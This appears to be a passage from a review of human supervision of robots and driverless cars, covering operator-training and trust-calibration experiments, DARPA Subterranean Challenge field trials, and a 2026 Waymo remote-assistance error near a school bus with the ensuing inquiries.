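Each question had five options, so guessing would have scored 20% on average. The tutorial clearly taught people something about the topics it covered, but they still got more than half of the questions on those topics wrong right after it. On the other topics, their answers didn't improve significantly, yet their confidence more than doubled. The figures for the covered topics are rough because they rest on only two questions, and the paper prints both as questions about the same button in the app.

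In the following weeks, people who had spent more time logged in to the app were more confident about the robot. On matters they could have learned, confidence correlated strongly with time logged in (0.62), but accuracy barely did (0.10). On matters they could not have learned, heavier users were again more confident (0.30) but gave fewer correct answers (−0.40).

The correlations are less certain than they look because they come from 67 questionnaires, and many people filled in more than one. In a simpler comparison of people with up to a week's contact and people with at least a month's, neither confidence nor accuracy changed significantly. But the averages also suggest that confidence grew faster than knowledge.

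Gebellí and colleagues attribute the lasting mistakes to a lack of feedback. If a nurse misunderstands how the robot recognises a standing patient, an ordinary alert does not reveal the mistake. Thellman and Ziemke's viewers, by contrast, improved after watching the robot point just once, because its answer showed directly whether they had been right. Practice with a robot that works well may therefore teach an operator little about its limits.

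Practice can improve performance. In the second of Tatasciore and colleagues' 2025 experiments on choosing vehicles, participants completed three blocks of missions, and the order in which they used the displays varied. Those who used a display in the last block accepted more correct advice and decided faster than those who used it in the first. They didn't reject more wrong advice, even though they had learned after every mission whether they were right.

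The fuller display had no advantage in the first block, but in the last block it helped people accept more correct advice and decide faster. Operators may need practice before an explanation display becomes useful, in which case short experiments would underestimate its value. This result needs to be repeated, because it comes from one of many comparisons and involved only about 30 people per display. Expert operators in field trials also learned through practice when to leave robots alone.

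The same experience with a robot can affect people's trust differently. In a study reported in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025), 51 people supervised a robot, and researchers fitted a mathematical model to each person's trust. They classed 59.2% of people as "ambivalent", 32.6% as "pessimistic" and 8.2% as "optimistic". The ambivalent group's trust appears to have risen and fallen about equally easily, while the pessimistic group seems to have responded more strongly to failures and the optimistic group to successes. An instructor therefore can't expect trainees who experience the same failures to all finish with the same trust.

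Even an accurate mental model can go out of date. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends "capability onboarding", structured first sessions in which people experience a robot's limits before they use it unsupervised. But it also warns that the robot's learned software may later improve while the user's idea of it stays the same, or that its hardware may wear out while months of uneventful use make the user more confident. If so, operators will need to practise again when the robot changes, and single-session experiments can't show how well their training lasts.

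### Telling people when their trust is wrong

Software can also monitor how people use its advice and prompt them when they seem to trust it too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) describes an experiment that tested such prompts while people agreed or disagreed with advice about uninhabited vehicles. All participants used both low- and high-transparency displays. When participants in one group trusted the software inappropriately, they received a message to take their time and check the display carefully.

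The fuller display helped, as it had in several earlier vehicle experiments. The feedback didn't make people more accurate or increase the benefit of the fuller display.

Okamura and Yamada (2020) had more success in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, which used a simulated drone that inspected roads for potholes. At each checkpoint, participants could use the drone's automatic inspection or examine a photograph themselves. The automatic inspection was right 90% of the time in good weather, but a thunderstorm after the sixth checkpoint reduced this to 50%. An on-screen indicator showed the reliability throughout.

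Somebody who chooses the automatic inspection presumably believes that the drone is more likely than they are to inspect the checkpoint correctly. The researchers counted the choice as over-trust if the person was in fact more likely to be correct. During the storm, the software warned anyone who made this choice and had also made it at one or both of the previous two checkpoints.

| Warning | Manual checks, good weather | Manual checks, storm | Accuracy in the storm |
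|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 22% | 60% |
| Red warning sign | 11% | 37% | 62% |
| Falling tone | 20% | 42% | 65% |
| Written message | 17% | 63% | 72% |
| Cartoon drone | 20% | 37% | 62% |

Without a warning, people mostly kept using the automatic inspection, even though they could see and hear the storm and the indicator showed that the drone had become unreliable. The written message, "This choice might not be a good idea", had the largest effect. People who received it were also better at distinguishing potholes from undamaged road than people who received no warning.

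Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the five groups, but the gain with the written message is about what one would expect. In the storm, people's manual inspections were 86% accurate and the drone's were 50% accurate, so checking 63% of sites by hand and leaving the rest to the drone should give 0.63 × 86 + 0.37 × 50 ≈ 73%. Checking 22% by hand should give 58%. The results exclude 78 of the 194 participants, most of whom had flown off the route and run out of time.

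The difference between the two experiments may come from what the warning allowed people to do. In the storm, people could do better just by obeying the message and choosing the manual inspection. The message about vehicles told people to look more carefully, but they still had to find any mistake themselves. Okamura and Yamada's result therefore shows that people will act on a specific warning, but not that they learned to judge the drone. The analysis ended at the fifteenth checkpoint, with the warnings still in use, so it can't show whether people would have kept checking without them.

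The researchers also knew in advance that people would outperform the drone in the storm. A real system would have to estimate both probabilities, and Okamura and Yamada suggest using sensor models and trial runs.

### Reviewing a finished mission

Military teams often learn from an after-action review, a structured discussion of what was supposed to happen in a mission, what happened, why, and what to do differently. Earlier research found that these reviews improve people's performance. A robot complicates the discussion because it can't explain why it stopped, so the team has to work that out from the robot's records.

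Dallas and colleagues designed the Virtual Spectator Interface (VSI) for this purpose. It replays a mission with coloured outlines showing whether each vehicle was driving itself (green), slowing down (orange), stopped (red) or under human control (cyan). It colours the road and obstacles green where the vehicle can carry on, yellow where it slows down and red where it needs help. Other marks show which objects the vehicle had flagged and how the operator had used the steering wheel, pedals and buttons.

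The researchers tested the VSI with 66 people who supervised two simulated ground vehicles on the mission with obstacle, caution and stop signs. After the mission, an experimenter went over four episodes with each person: the moment when both vehicles needed attention, an obstacle that the vehicle could pass by itself, and two encounters with objects that might have been targets.

One group saw these episodes in the VSI, and another saw a plain screen recording. The third group saw no replay, and the experimenter described to them what they had done. The experimenter also told all three groups what they should have done, which may have been the most useful information. In a full after-action review, people are meant to discover the lessons themselves. Everyone then supervised a second mission on a new map.

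| Average gain between missions | VSI | Plain recording | Verbal description | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 24% | 16% | 20% | 0.37 |
| Situation awareness | 19% | 9.7% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Situation awareness, people who began below average | 72% | 22% | 42% | 0.10 |

The paper's abstract reports that the VSI improved awareness more than the other reviews did, but across the whole sample, people who heard only a verbal description gained slightly more on average. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant.

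These results don't show that the reviews work equally well, either. Gains in awareness varied widely between individuals, with a standard deviation of roughly 40 percentage points. With about 22 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two reviews only if the difference was about 34 points or more. To detect a nine-point difference, like the one between the VSI and the plain recording, the researchers would have needed around 300 people per group.

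### Did the reviews cause the improvement?

Across all 66 people, average performance rose from 8.7 to 10.4 and awareness from 22 to 24 out of 30. Dallas and colleagues conclude that the reviews had a significant effect on performance. But everyone had a review, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice, as they acknowledge. Practice alone could plausibly explain the gains, because Tatasciore and colleagues' participants improved without any review.

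The second mission may also have been easier. All participants used the same new map, on which vehicles driving without stops would have finished in 552 seconds, compared with 783 on the first map. The researchers subtracted these times from participants' results, which corrects for the length of the route but not for the difficulty of the hazards. If half the participants had used the maps in the opposite order, a difference in difficulty would have cancelled out.

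The performance score is hard to interpret. The paper's formula adds the time spent on interventions, where less is better, to the number of correct flagging decisions, where more is better. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers converted seconds into points.

A statistical error probably makes the study's evidence look weaker than it is. The paper says it compared the two missions with a paired test, which measures how much each person changed. With 66 pairs, that test has 65 degrees of freedom, but the paper reports 130. That is the number for an unpaired test, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from 132 different people (66 + 66 − 2 = 130). Recalculating an unpaired test from the published averages and standard deviations gives results similar to the paper's.

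An unpaired test is usually less sensitive here because it ignores that some people score well both times. The paper reports a borderline rise in awareness (t = 1.96, p = 0.05). If people's scores on the two missions correlated at 0.5, a paired test would give a t of about 2.8, which is clearly significant. Awareness therefore probably rose between the missions, though this wouldn't show that the reviews caused the rise.

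### The people who began with low awareness

Dallas and colleagues base their case for the VSI mainly on the participants who scored below average for awareness on the first mission. The paper reports 28 people in the lower group and 32 in the higher group, a total of 60, but the degrees of freedom in its tests imply 28 and 38, a total of 66. The "32" therefore looks like a misprint, and the analysis doesn't seem to have left anybody out.

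A more serious problem is that people chosen for a low score tend to do better next time even if they learn nothing. Part of a low score is bad luck, such as a question about the vehicle the person wasn't watching, and bad luck seldom repeats itself. Suppose the average is 22 on both missions and the correlation between people's scores is 0.5. People who scored 12 on the first mission would then score, on average, 22 + 0.5 × (12 − 22) = 17 on the second, a gain of 42% without any learning.

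This effect would occur after all three reviews, so it can't by itself explain why the VSI group gained most. But the researchers measured gains as a percentage of each person's first score, which makes the averages very sensitive to the lowest scorers. Six more correct answers are a gain of 100% for somebody who started with 6, but only 30% for somebody who started with 20. The measure also distorts the results for the whole sample. Average awareness rose by 9%, from 22 to 24, but the individual percentage gains averaged about 16%.

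The VSI average may depend on very few people. If each review group had 22 members, the published averages and standard deviations allow at most seven low scorers in the VSI group. One person who went from 5 correct answers to 15 would have gained 200%, which would add almost 29 percentage points to the average of a group of seven. Comparing the groups' second scores while adjusting for their first scores would have avoided this problem.

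The comparison closest to significance was between the VSI and the plain recording (p = 0.08). Dallas and colleagues conclude that the VSI is more effective for people with low awareness than for people with high awareness, but they didn't test whether its effect differed between the two groups. They tested each group separately and found no significant difference between reviews in either. The large gains among low scorers are a reason to run another experiment with enough low scorers to detect an effect, but they aren't evidence that the VSI helps them.

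The paper offers two explanations for how the VSI might have worked. The first is that people in every condition improved because seeing their own steering and braking helped them reflect. This can't explain the improvement in the other two groups, who didn't see marks showing their steering and braking. The second is that the colours gave people with low awareness a better mental model of the vehicles. That is possible, but no test required people to predict how a vehicle would behave in a new situation.

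The replay may also have taught people little new about when to take over, because its colours mostly repeated the signs and status messages they had already seen during the mission. The vehicles' wrong flags were harder to understand. The VSI marked which objects a vehicle had flagged but didn't show why, so operators could learn that a flag was wrong but not when to expect the next mistake.

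## Field trials with expert operators

Most people in the training experiments spent no more than a few hours with a robot, usually a simulated one. Operators who have run a hundred missions with the same robots have had far more time to learn what the robots can do by themselves. In field trials, operators also face problems that simulations tend to leave out, such as lost radio links and robots that fall over.

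Much of this evidence comes from the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, the underground search competition that allowed each team one human supervisor. Robots explored unknown tunnels and caves, looking for objects such as backpacks, drills and heated mannequins that represented survivors. Teams scored a point for each object they identified correctly and located to within five metres. In the 2021 final, a team led by the Australian research agency CSIRO tied for the top score and came second on a tie-break. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) examines how much the operator contributes, using that team's robots.

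### Missions with and without an operator in control

Robinson and colleagues analysed 16 missions, but only 12 compare the two conditions. The other four were hour-long runs in natural caves, all with an operator in control.

The researchers set up a different outdoor course on each of three days at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. The courses had ramps, stairs, rocks, dark tunnels and dead ends, and each contained 16 objects. Two tracked robots and one or two four-legged Spots had 30 minutes to find them. Two expert operators each ran every course twice. In the first run, they could steer a robot, send it to a chosen point or change which areas it explored first. In the second, they could only start the robots and confirm or reject the objects the robots reported.

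The second kind of run wasn't fully autonomous. The detection software raised so many false alarms that a person had to check its reports, and safety staff with an emergency stop followed every robot. But the operator couldn't free a stuck robot or send it somewhere more promising.

*Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* (Kottege, Williams and colleagues, 2023) describes the interface the team used in the competition. One window showed a map with an icon for each robot. A coloured ring around the icon showed the robot's radio connection, missing data, mission state and any errors. Markers on the map showed the robots' tasks, which the operator could reassign or cancel, and shaded regions showed where the operator had raised or lowered the priority of exploring. A second window listed photographs of possible objects beside a map of their positions. In terms of the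 SAT model, the operator could see what the robots were doing, but the description mentions no display of why they were doing it.

| Course | Operator | Robots | Objects found, operator in control | Objects found, robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | B | 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | A | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | B | 3 | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | A | 3 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | B | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Total | | | 90 of 96 | 79 of 96 |

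The paper's text gives the second total as 81, which seems to include two objects that the operator confirmed after time had run out.

Seven of the 11 extra finds came from a single pair of missions. In that pair's run without an operator, the robots found seven objects. They had trouble with a narrow gap the researchers had added to the course, and safety staff stopped one robot after it caught on temporary fencing. The robots found nothing new for more than 12 minutes. In the other five pairs, the totals were 76 with an operator in control and 72 without. Three of the six pairs were ties, and the score was higher with an operator in the other three. Even if operator control made no difference, the same condition would score higher in all three untied pairs a quarter of the time.

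With an operator in control, the robots also covered about 11% more ground. They had two safety incidents instead of three, which is too small a difference to mean much. These results suggest that experts help mainly by rescuing the occasional mission that would otherwise go badly, rather than by improving every mission a little.

### What stepping in gained and cost

Robinson and colleagues did not count how many interventions helped and how many did harm, but their lists of objects found allow a rough comparison. With an operator in control, the robots found 13 objects that they missed when alone on the same course, and missed two that they found when alone. Some of these differences would have arisen by chance, because the robots didn't take the same route every time.

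The operators rarely steered the robots, averaging two minutes per mission. They mostly let the robots drive themselves towards areas or tasks the operators had chosen. They said they stepped in to save time, get robots through narrow gaps and send them to parts of the course they had overlooked. In the four cave runs, operators steered for less than 4% of the time, and their directions led to two of the 16 finds.

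*Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (2023) gives a clearer count of manual takeovers, from another team in the competition final. After launching the robots, the supervisor took manual control five times, for a total of 18 minutes out of 60. Two of these takeovers, through a narrow cave passage and a foggy tunnel, led to 8 of the team's 18 points. One failed because the radio link kept dropping while the supervisor tried to walk a robot downstairs. The other two were precautions to keep robots from leaving the course, although their software should have prevented that. The robots might have scored elsewhere without the two successful takeovers, but they couldn't plan a route through the fog by themselves.

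Operators can also use what they know about a robot's weaknesses without steering it. In each of the CSIRO team's two preliminary runs at the final, a Spot fell while crossing train tracks. The supervisor learned from these falls and lowered the priority of the area leading to the tracks for the decisive run. The next Spot avoided that accident and later climbed the stairs to a subway platform while out of radio contact.

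Operators can cause accidents by taking control of a robot. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators recalled an earlier cave run in which the operators took control because they lacked confidence in the autonomy, then rolled the robots over and damaged the hardware.

Operators in control also neglect other tasks, though this is harder to notice. On the first mission, a robot photographed the survivor mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't look at the picture until almost 11 minutes into the mission and reported the find three minutes later. Across all missions, operators in control took an average of 1 minute 43 seconds to look at a correct detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to report it. When they couldn't intervene, these delays averaged 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds.

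Part of that difference may come from the order of the runs. Operators were always in control in the first run, so by the second they had already seen many of the same objects in the same places. But they also rated their mental demand, time pressure and effort significantly higher when they were in control, which fits the explanation that directing the robots left less time for the pictures.

### Learning to leave the robots alone

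Both operators had taken part in about 100 missions, half of them as lead operator. Even so, watching the robots without being able to help changed their opinions. (The paper numbers the operators differently in its results and its interviews, but the mission numbers show who said what.)

Operator B described the close management that the team had struggled with: "you just want to take over because you don't trust them". After the first run without control, B concluded that the robots divided the course among themselves well and needed little help. On the second day, B thought the robots had chosen paths that would leave too little time to cover the course, but they covered it. B decided to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". On the third day, B tried to stay hands-off except in narrow gaps, and found all 16 objects. The robots then found all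 16 without B's direction, about four minutes sooner.

B recommended that new operators begin by watching the robots work autonomously, to see what they can do without intervention and become confident in those abilities. B and a colleague had built up their own trust over time. The recommendation has some merit, because an operator who always steps in never finds out what the robot would have done, even by reviewing the mission afterward.

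Operator A was more guarded, saying the robots were "more capable than I gave them credit for" but less efficient than when A could help. A had watched the run in which they found only seven objects, and thought a short push past the obstacle or a couple of waypoints would have got them moving again. A was also frustrated to watch them make mistakes, and thought it lucky that the Spot had not wandered into a playground, where it would almost certainly have fallen.

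The contrast between the operators suggests that newcomers should watch more than one run. They need to see that the robots can work without help, as in the final mission, and that the robots can get stuck in narrow gaps, as in A's worst run.

### Calibration or familiarity

The operators' trust may have grown because they had learned when the robots need help (calibration) or because they had simply become more comfortable with them (familiarity). Some of their comments suggest calibration. B planned to watch the robots in narrow gaps but otherwise leave them alone, which is the specificity that Lee and See ask for. The operator who had seen worse results was also less enthusiastic. B also said that the software had improved a great deal in the previous 6 to 12 months, so some increase in trust was justified.

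Familiarity better explains other remarks. Operator B said, "The more I see them run, the more confident I am", which describes the effect of exposure rather than of any particular evidence. B had also mispredicted the robots' behavior after about 100 missions. Operator A reported intervening more on one mission partly because of a bad mood, which was unrelated to the robots' abilities.

A fall in the number of interventions wouldn't be enough to answer the question. Suppose a robot runs into difficulty 100 times and would fail to recover by itself in 20 of them. The invented figures below show what two kinds of learning would look like.

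| | Interventions where the robot would fail (of 20) | Interventions where it would recover (of 80) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before watching the autonomy | 16 | 40 | 56 |
| Afterwards, if the operator is better calibrated | 16 | 10 | 26 |
| Afterwards, if the operator is only more relaxed | 7 | 18 | 25 |

The totals are nearly the same, but the relaxed operator now misses most of the cases where the robot needs help. To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what the robot would have done if left alone.

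During the missions without operator control, the operators could have pressed a button whenever they wanted to step in and predicted whether the robot would recover, and the researchers could then have checked those predictions against what happened. Robinson and colleagues recorded the operators' comments during the missions, which may include some predictions, but did not analyse them in the paper. A comparison group that spent the same amount of time running missions in the usual way would show whether watching the autonomy teaches operators anything that more practice doesn't.

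Both operators had worked with the system for at least two years, and one said they were part of the team that set up the experiment. They know the robots unusually well but also have reasons to want the autonomy to succeed. Their accounts help us understand how experts think, but can't show how much an outside operator, such as a firefighter, would come to trust the same robots.

### Comparing an intervention with leaving the robot alone

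*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator experiment by several CSIRO researchers in which 27 people watched a tracked robot explore four tunnel systems based on real missions. They saw a map with the robot's planned path, its camera view and its status. In each tunnel system, they could intervene once by giving the robot a new point to drive to. The researchers then ran the simulation forward and compared the area the robot explored with the area it would have explored without help.

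The participants included 11 novices, 11 people with some knowledge of robotics, and five experienced operators. Novices intervened significantly earlier than the others, usually when the robot stopped or came close to an obstacle. Experienced operators gave the robot more time to recover. The robot explored more after interventions by experienced and intermediate participants than it did alone, but novices' interventions brought no significant improvement.

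Where people sent the robot also mattered. In one tunnel system, novice and intermediate participants sent it into a narrow passage it couldn't handle, while experienced operators steered it away. In another, the robot didn't get stuck, and it did better alone than after human intervention. Its real mistake came near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few people noticed and corrected this. Even the experienced operators found it hard to be patient, and one admitted that the robot would probably have corrected itself if they had waited.

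Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experienced operators (7.0 and 6.8 out of 10), while the intermediate group averaged only 4.2. Eight of the 27 people didn't give a rating, so these averages are rough, but they are still a reason not to judge operators' readiness by their self-reported confidence.

The evidence on expertise is weaker than the paper's statistics suggest. Each person intervened four times, but the analysis appears to have treated the 108 interventions as coming from 108 people, since the reported 96 degrees of freedom equal 108 minus the 12 combinations of tunnel system and group. With only five experienced participants, one or two unusually good operators could account for much of the experienced group's advantage. Some of the five also used this simulator every day, so they may have been better at placing points on its map as well as at judging the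 robot.

### Watching cameras and answering alerts

Most participants wanted the robot to ask for help so that they didn't have to notice the problem themselves. Alerts help only if the operator has time to check them and most are worth checking. In the CSIRO team's first preliminary run at the final, the robots tried to send the supervisor 188 reports of possible objects in 30 minutes, or about one every 10 seconds, and only 13 were correct. Checking them all at five seconds each would take more than half the run. About a quarter of the false alarms were parts of the robots, an error the team fixed before the next run.

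Camera monitoring can make up for detections that the software misses. In the other team's final run, the supervisor scored five points by spotting objects in the robots' video that the software hadn't reported. The supervisor saw four in live video and found the fifth by going back through stored pictures in the last few minutes. But the video can also draw attention away from other work. After one mission without control, Operator B admitted reporting some objects late after being "distracted by robots doing cool things".

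In *Attune*, Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026) studied what draws people's eyes when they watch several robots. They recruited 12 people on a university campus to watch eight minutes of recorded video of two mobile robots with grippers. The paper does not describe any of them as robot operators. The robots did household tasks or searched a hallway for a missing person, and each appeared in three camera views. An eye tracker recorded when participants looked from one robot to the other. Afterwards, participants replayed some of these moments and explained why they had switched.

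The researchers scored each robot activity by comparing how often people switched to the robot during it with how much of the video it took up. If a robot spent 10% of the video grasping but attracted 20% of the switches while doing so, grasping would score 2. Precise gripper movements and purposeful actions scored above 1, while driving and standing idle scored below 1. When people couldn't tell what a robot was trying to do, they watched more passively. One participant grew bored when a robot got stuck and paid attention again when it seemed to have found something.

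That tendency could be a serious problem for an operator, because a stuck robot is often the one that needs help. Operator B described one such case, in which a robot's motor failed and the screen didn't make this clear. B found out only by checking on the robot and seeing that it hadn't moved. B wanted an alert for such faults.

Zhou and colleagues' results give only a first indication of how operators would behave. Participants had to talk to the robots while watching them, which may have changed where they looked, and some weren't sure whether their explanations were real memories. They had no faults to correct or alerts to answer, and eight minutes is too short to show how attention fades over a shift. The researchers suggest combining the method with alerts to see whether operators keep watching a robot after an alert directs them to it.

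The field missions also don't show whether better explanations would help, because Robinson and colleagues' operators used the same interface throughout. Both operators asked for more information. Operator A wanted warnings about terrain that was more dangerous than it looked on the map, and operator B wanted fault alerts. To test these additions, researchers would have to switch them on for a random half of the missions and recruit operators who had not helped to build the robots.

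## Remote assistance to driverless cars: an incident and the official inquiries

Driverless taxis already ask for help, as most participants in the tunnel simulator study wanted their robot to do. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere answers a vehicle's questions or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In January 2026, a remote assistant gave a wrong answer to a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The car then drove past a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas.

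### How a car asks for help

Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) and the company's later statements describe roughly these steps:

1. The car reaches a situation that its software finds ambiguous, such as cones in an unusual pattern. It may stop, or it may carry on while it waits for advice.
2. It sends a question, such as which lane the cones are meant to close.
3. Waymo's system passes the question to a free agent who holds a certificate for that type of request.
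4. The agent can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, look at a three-dimensional drawing of what the car has detected, and rewind the video. The agent then answers.
5. The software combines the answer with its own sensor data and either acts on the advice or rejects it.

Agents can also tell a car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries. An agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

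Agents don't watch the cars between requests. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Responding only to requests spares agents long, uneventful monitoring. But a car sends a request only when its software detects uncertainty, so agents may never be alerted to a mistake the software makes with high confidence. When a request does arrive, the situation is already under way and the agent has seconds to understand it.

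Companies describe the role of remote agents differently. Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, told a US senator that its agents are like the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Waymo rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers because those dispatchers follow a flight from start to finish.

### The school bus in Austin

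The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents but can't impose rules, published a preliminary account in March. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the incident happened at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in daylight and clear weather. The road had two lanes in each direction, a left-turn lane and no central divider. A westbound bus had stopped in the right lane with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals.

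An empty Waymo car came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by on the Waymo car's right, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and there was no crash.

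Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives the order of events but doesn't say that one caused the other.

Waymo has described its general practice, but the NTSB has published very little about this particular agent.

| | Waymo's general practice | Published about the Austin exchange |
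|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Outside cameras, a 3D view and a rewind function, with different tools for different requests | Nothing |
| Time to answer | A matter of seconds on average, including transmission | The order of events, but no times |
| Training | A certificate for each type of request, with retraining every six months | Only that the agent was in Novi |
| Use of the answer | The software can reject it | The car moved off after receiving it |

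The agent may therefore have seen a clear live view of the bus and misread it, or seen something much less informative. The NTSB is still investigating the cause. Philip Koopman, who researches self-driving car safety, expected a final report to take 12 to 24 months (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

### Why the agent might have answered "No"

The prompt's wording may have contributed to the error. It combines two questions, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active, and "No" is correct if either condition fails. So the answer doesn't show whether the agent recognised the bus but missed the lights, looked at the wrong vehicle, or pressed the wrong button. Two separate questions would have shown which part the agent got wrong. An option such as "can't tell" would have given an unsure agent a safer choice, but the NTSB doesn't say whether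 one was available.

The agent may also have seen poor images. The lights flash, so a still picture can show them dark, although the stop arms should be visible. The three westbound cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus, so one of them may have hidden the signals if it was still there when the agent looked. The car that passed just before the answer probably didn't hide them, because it was on the other side of the Waymo car from the bus.

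Time pressure could also have been a factor, as it was in two of the Australian vehicle experiments. Waymo measures agents by "correctness and handling time", which gives them a reason to answer quickly. But nobody has published how long this agent took to answer, and there was little need to hurry because the car was empty and stationary.

The agent may have been distracted, or may have expected the answer to be "No" after a run of similar prompts where "No" was correct. If the video showed other cars driving past the bus, the agent could have inferred that the bus wasn't loading. No published evidence supports or excludes any of these explanations, and more than one could be true.

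Investigators could narrow down the possible causes of the agent's error, because Waymo says it logs every exchange. They could replay the same images and question to, say, 50 other certified agents. If 20 also answered "No", the view or the wording would be the likely cause, but if none did, a lapse by one person would be more likely. Giving some of the agents two separate questions, or more time, would help show which change prevents the error.

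### Why the car followed the answer

The agent's mistake affected the car's driving only because the software acted on it. This is the reverse of the usual over-reliance problem, in which a person follows a machine that is wrong.

Software that treats an answer as evidence rather than an order can sometimes avoid this. As a hypothetical example, suppose the car's software put the probability of active signals at 90% before asking, and agents answer such questions wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability would be (0.9 × 0.02) ÷ (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98), or about 16%. Waiting behind the bus would cause only a small delay, while passing it could kill a child, so the car should stay where it is or ask another agent. But if the software had started at 50%, the same answer would reduce the probability to 2%. The NTSB hasn't said what probability the software had assigned or how it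 weighed the answer.

All seven companies in the Senate inquiry gave assurances that their software would not act on dangerous advice. The inquiry's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on this. The criticism is fair, but the assurance may apply better to some errors than to others. In Waymo's own example, a car delays taking a suggested path because a cyclist is about to cross it, which the car can detect with its sensors. In Austin, the agent gave a wrong answer about what the scene meant, and detecting a clear road ahead would not have exposed the mistake.

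A fuller prompt, such as "Red lights and two stop arms detected. Is this a school bus loading passengers?", might have helped by directing the agent's attention to the evidence. It might also have made agents more likely to agree with the car when its detections were wrong. In earlier experiments, some people accepted wrong advice when it came with an explanation. The 3D view on the agent's screen may already have shown the detections, in which case the agent missed or disregarded them.

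### The Senate inquiry

Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to seven companies on 3 February 2026 with 14 questions about their remote agents. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published its findings on 31 March and argued for stricter rules. The findings come from one senator's office, not a Senate committee, but readers can check many of its claims against the companies' letters, which the office also released.

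| Company | Where agents work | Can agents move the vehicle directly? | Training described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Courses, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | Multi-day course, simulations, tests, then supervised work with real vehicles |
| Motional | Nevada | No | About 60 days of classes, closed-course practice and supervised work |
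| Nuro | United States | No | A "structured" programme, with few details |
| Tesla | Texas, California | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Classroom and driving instruction, simulated cases, sign-off by a team lead |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph; never used outside training | Lectures, shadowing, replays of real events, a test for each type of request |
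| Zoox | United States | No | Follows California's rules and industry recommendations |

The companies describe what they teach agents but not how well agents perform afterwards, and none of the letters gives an error rate. Waymo's reply says that an outside firm, TÜV SÜD, audited its programme in 2025 and found that it followed an industry code of practice. The audit is evidence that the training takes place as described, but not of how often agents answer correctly.

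Every company declined to say how often its vehicles send requests for help. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of its software, because the car resolves the vast majority before an agent answers. The number would still help outsiders judge how busy agents are and how many wrong answers to expect.

Waymo's staffing figures don't show how often its cars request help. The company reported 400,000 trips a week, or about 2,400 an hour, which is 34 an hour for each of the 70 agents. If every trip produced one request, agents would have an average of nearly two minutes to answer each, and Waymo says answers take seconds. The same staff could therefore handle one request per trip or one in every 50 trips.

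Markey also asked for details of any crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional reported no such crash or near miss. Waymo and May Mobility called the information confidential, Zoox referred to its public crash reports, and the others gave no direct answer. Waymo's letter is dated 17 February, five weeks after the Austin incident and two weeks before the NTSB described the agent's error. The error would not have appeared in crash reports, because there was no crash.

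#### Distance and delay

The report criticises Waymo for basing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not a US one. Waymo replied that it trains these agents on local road rules and that only US staff handle the most complex emergencies. The agent who made the Austin error was in Michigan, so the error isn't evidence against using agents in the Philippines. The report also raises the question of whether that agent held a US licence. Waymo requires all agents to hold a driving licence, so the agent probably had a US one, but the NTSB hasn't confirmed it.

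Another question in the report is whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds from its US centres and 250 from abroad. A car travelling at 35 mph covers almost four metres in 250 milliseconds, which matters to someone steering it remotely. In this incident, the Waymo car and the bus were both stationary, and the stop arms were still out when the car passed, so a picture a fraction of a second old would have shown much the same scene. Only a far longer delay, or an image from before the bus put out its signals, could explain the agent's answer.

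### A separate software fault

Waymo's cars had already passed school buses for a different reason. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating on 17 October 2025 after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

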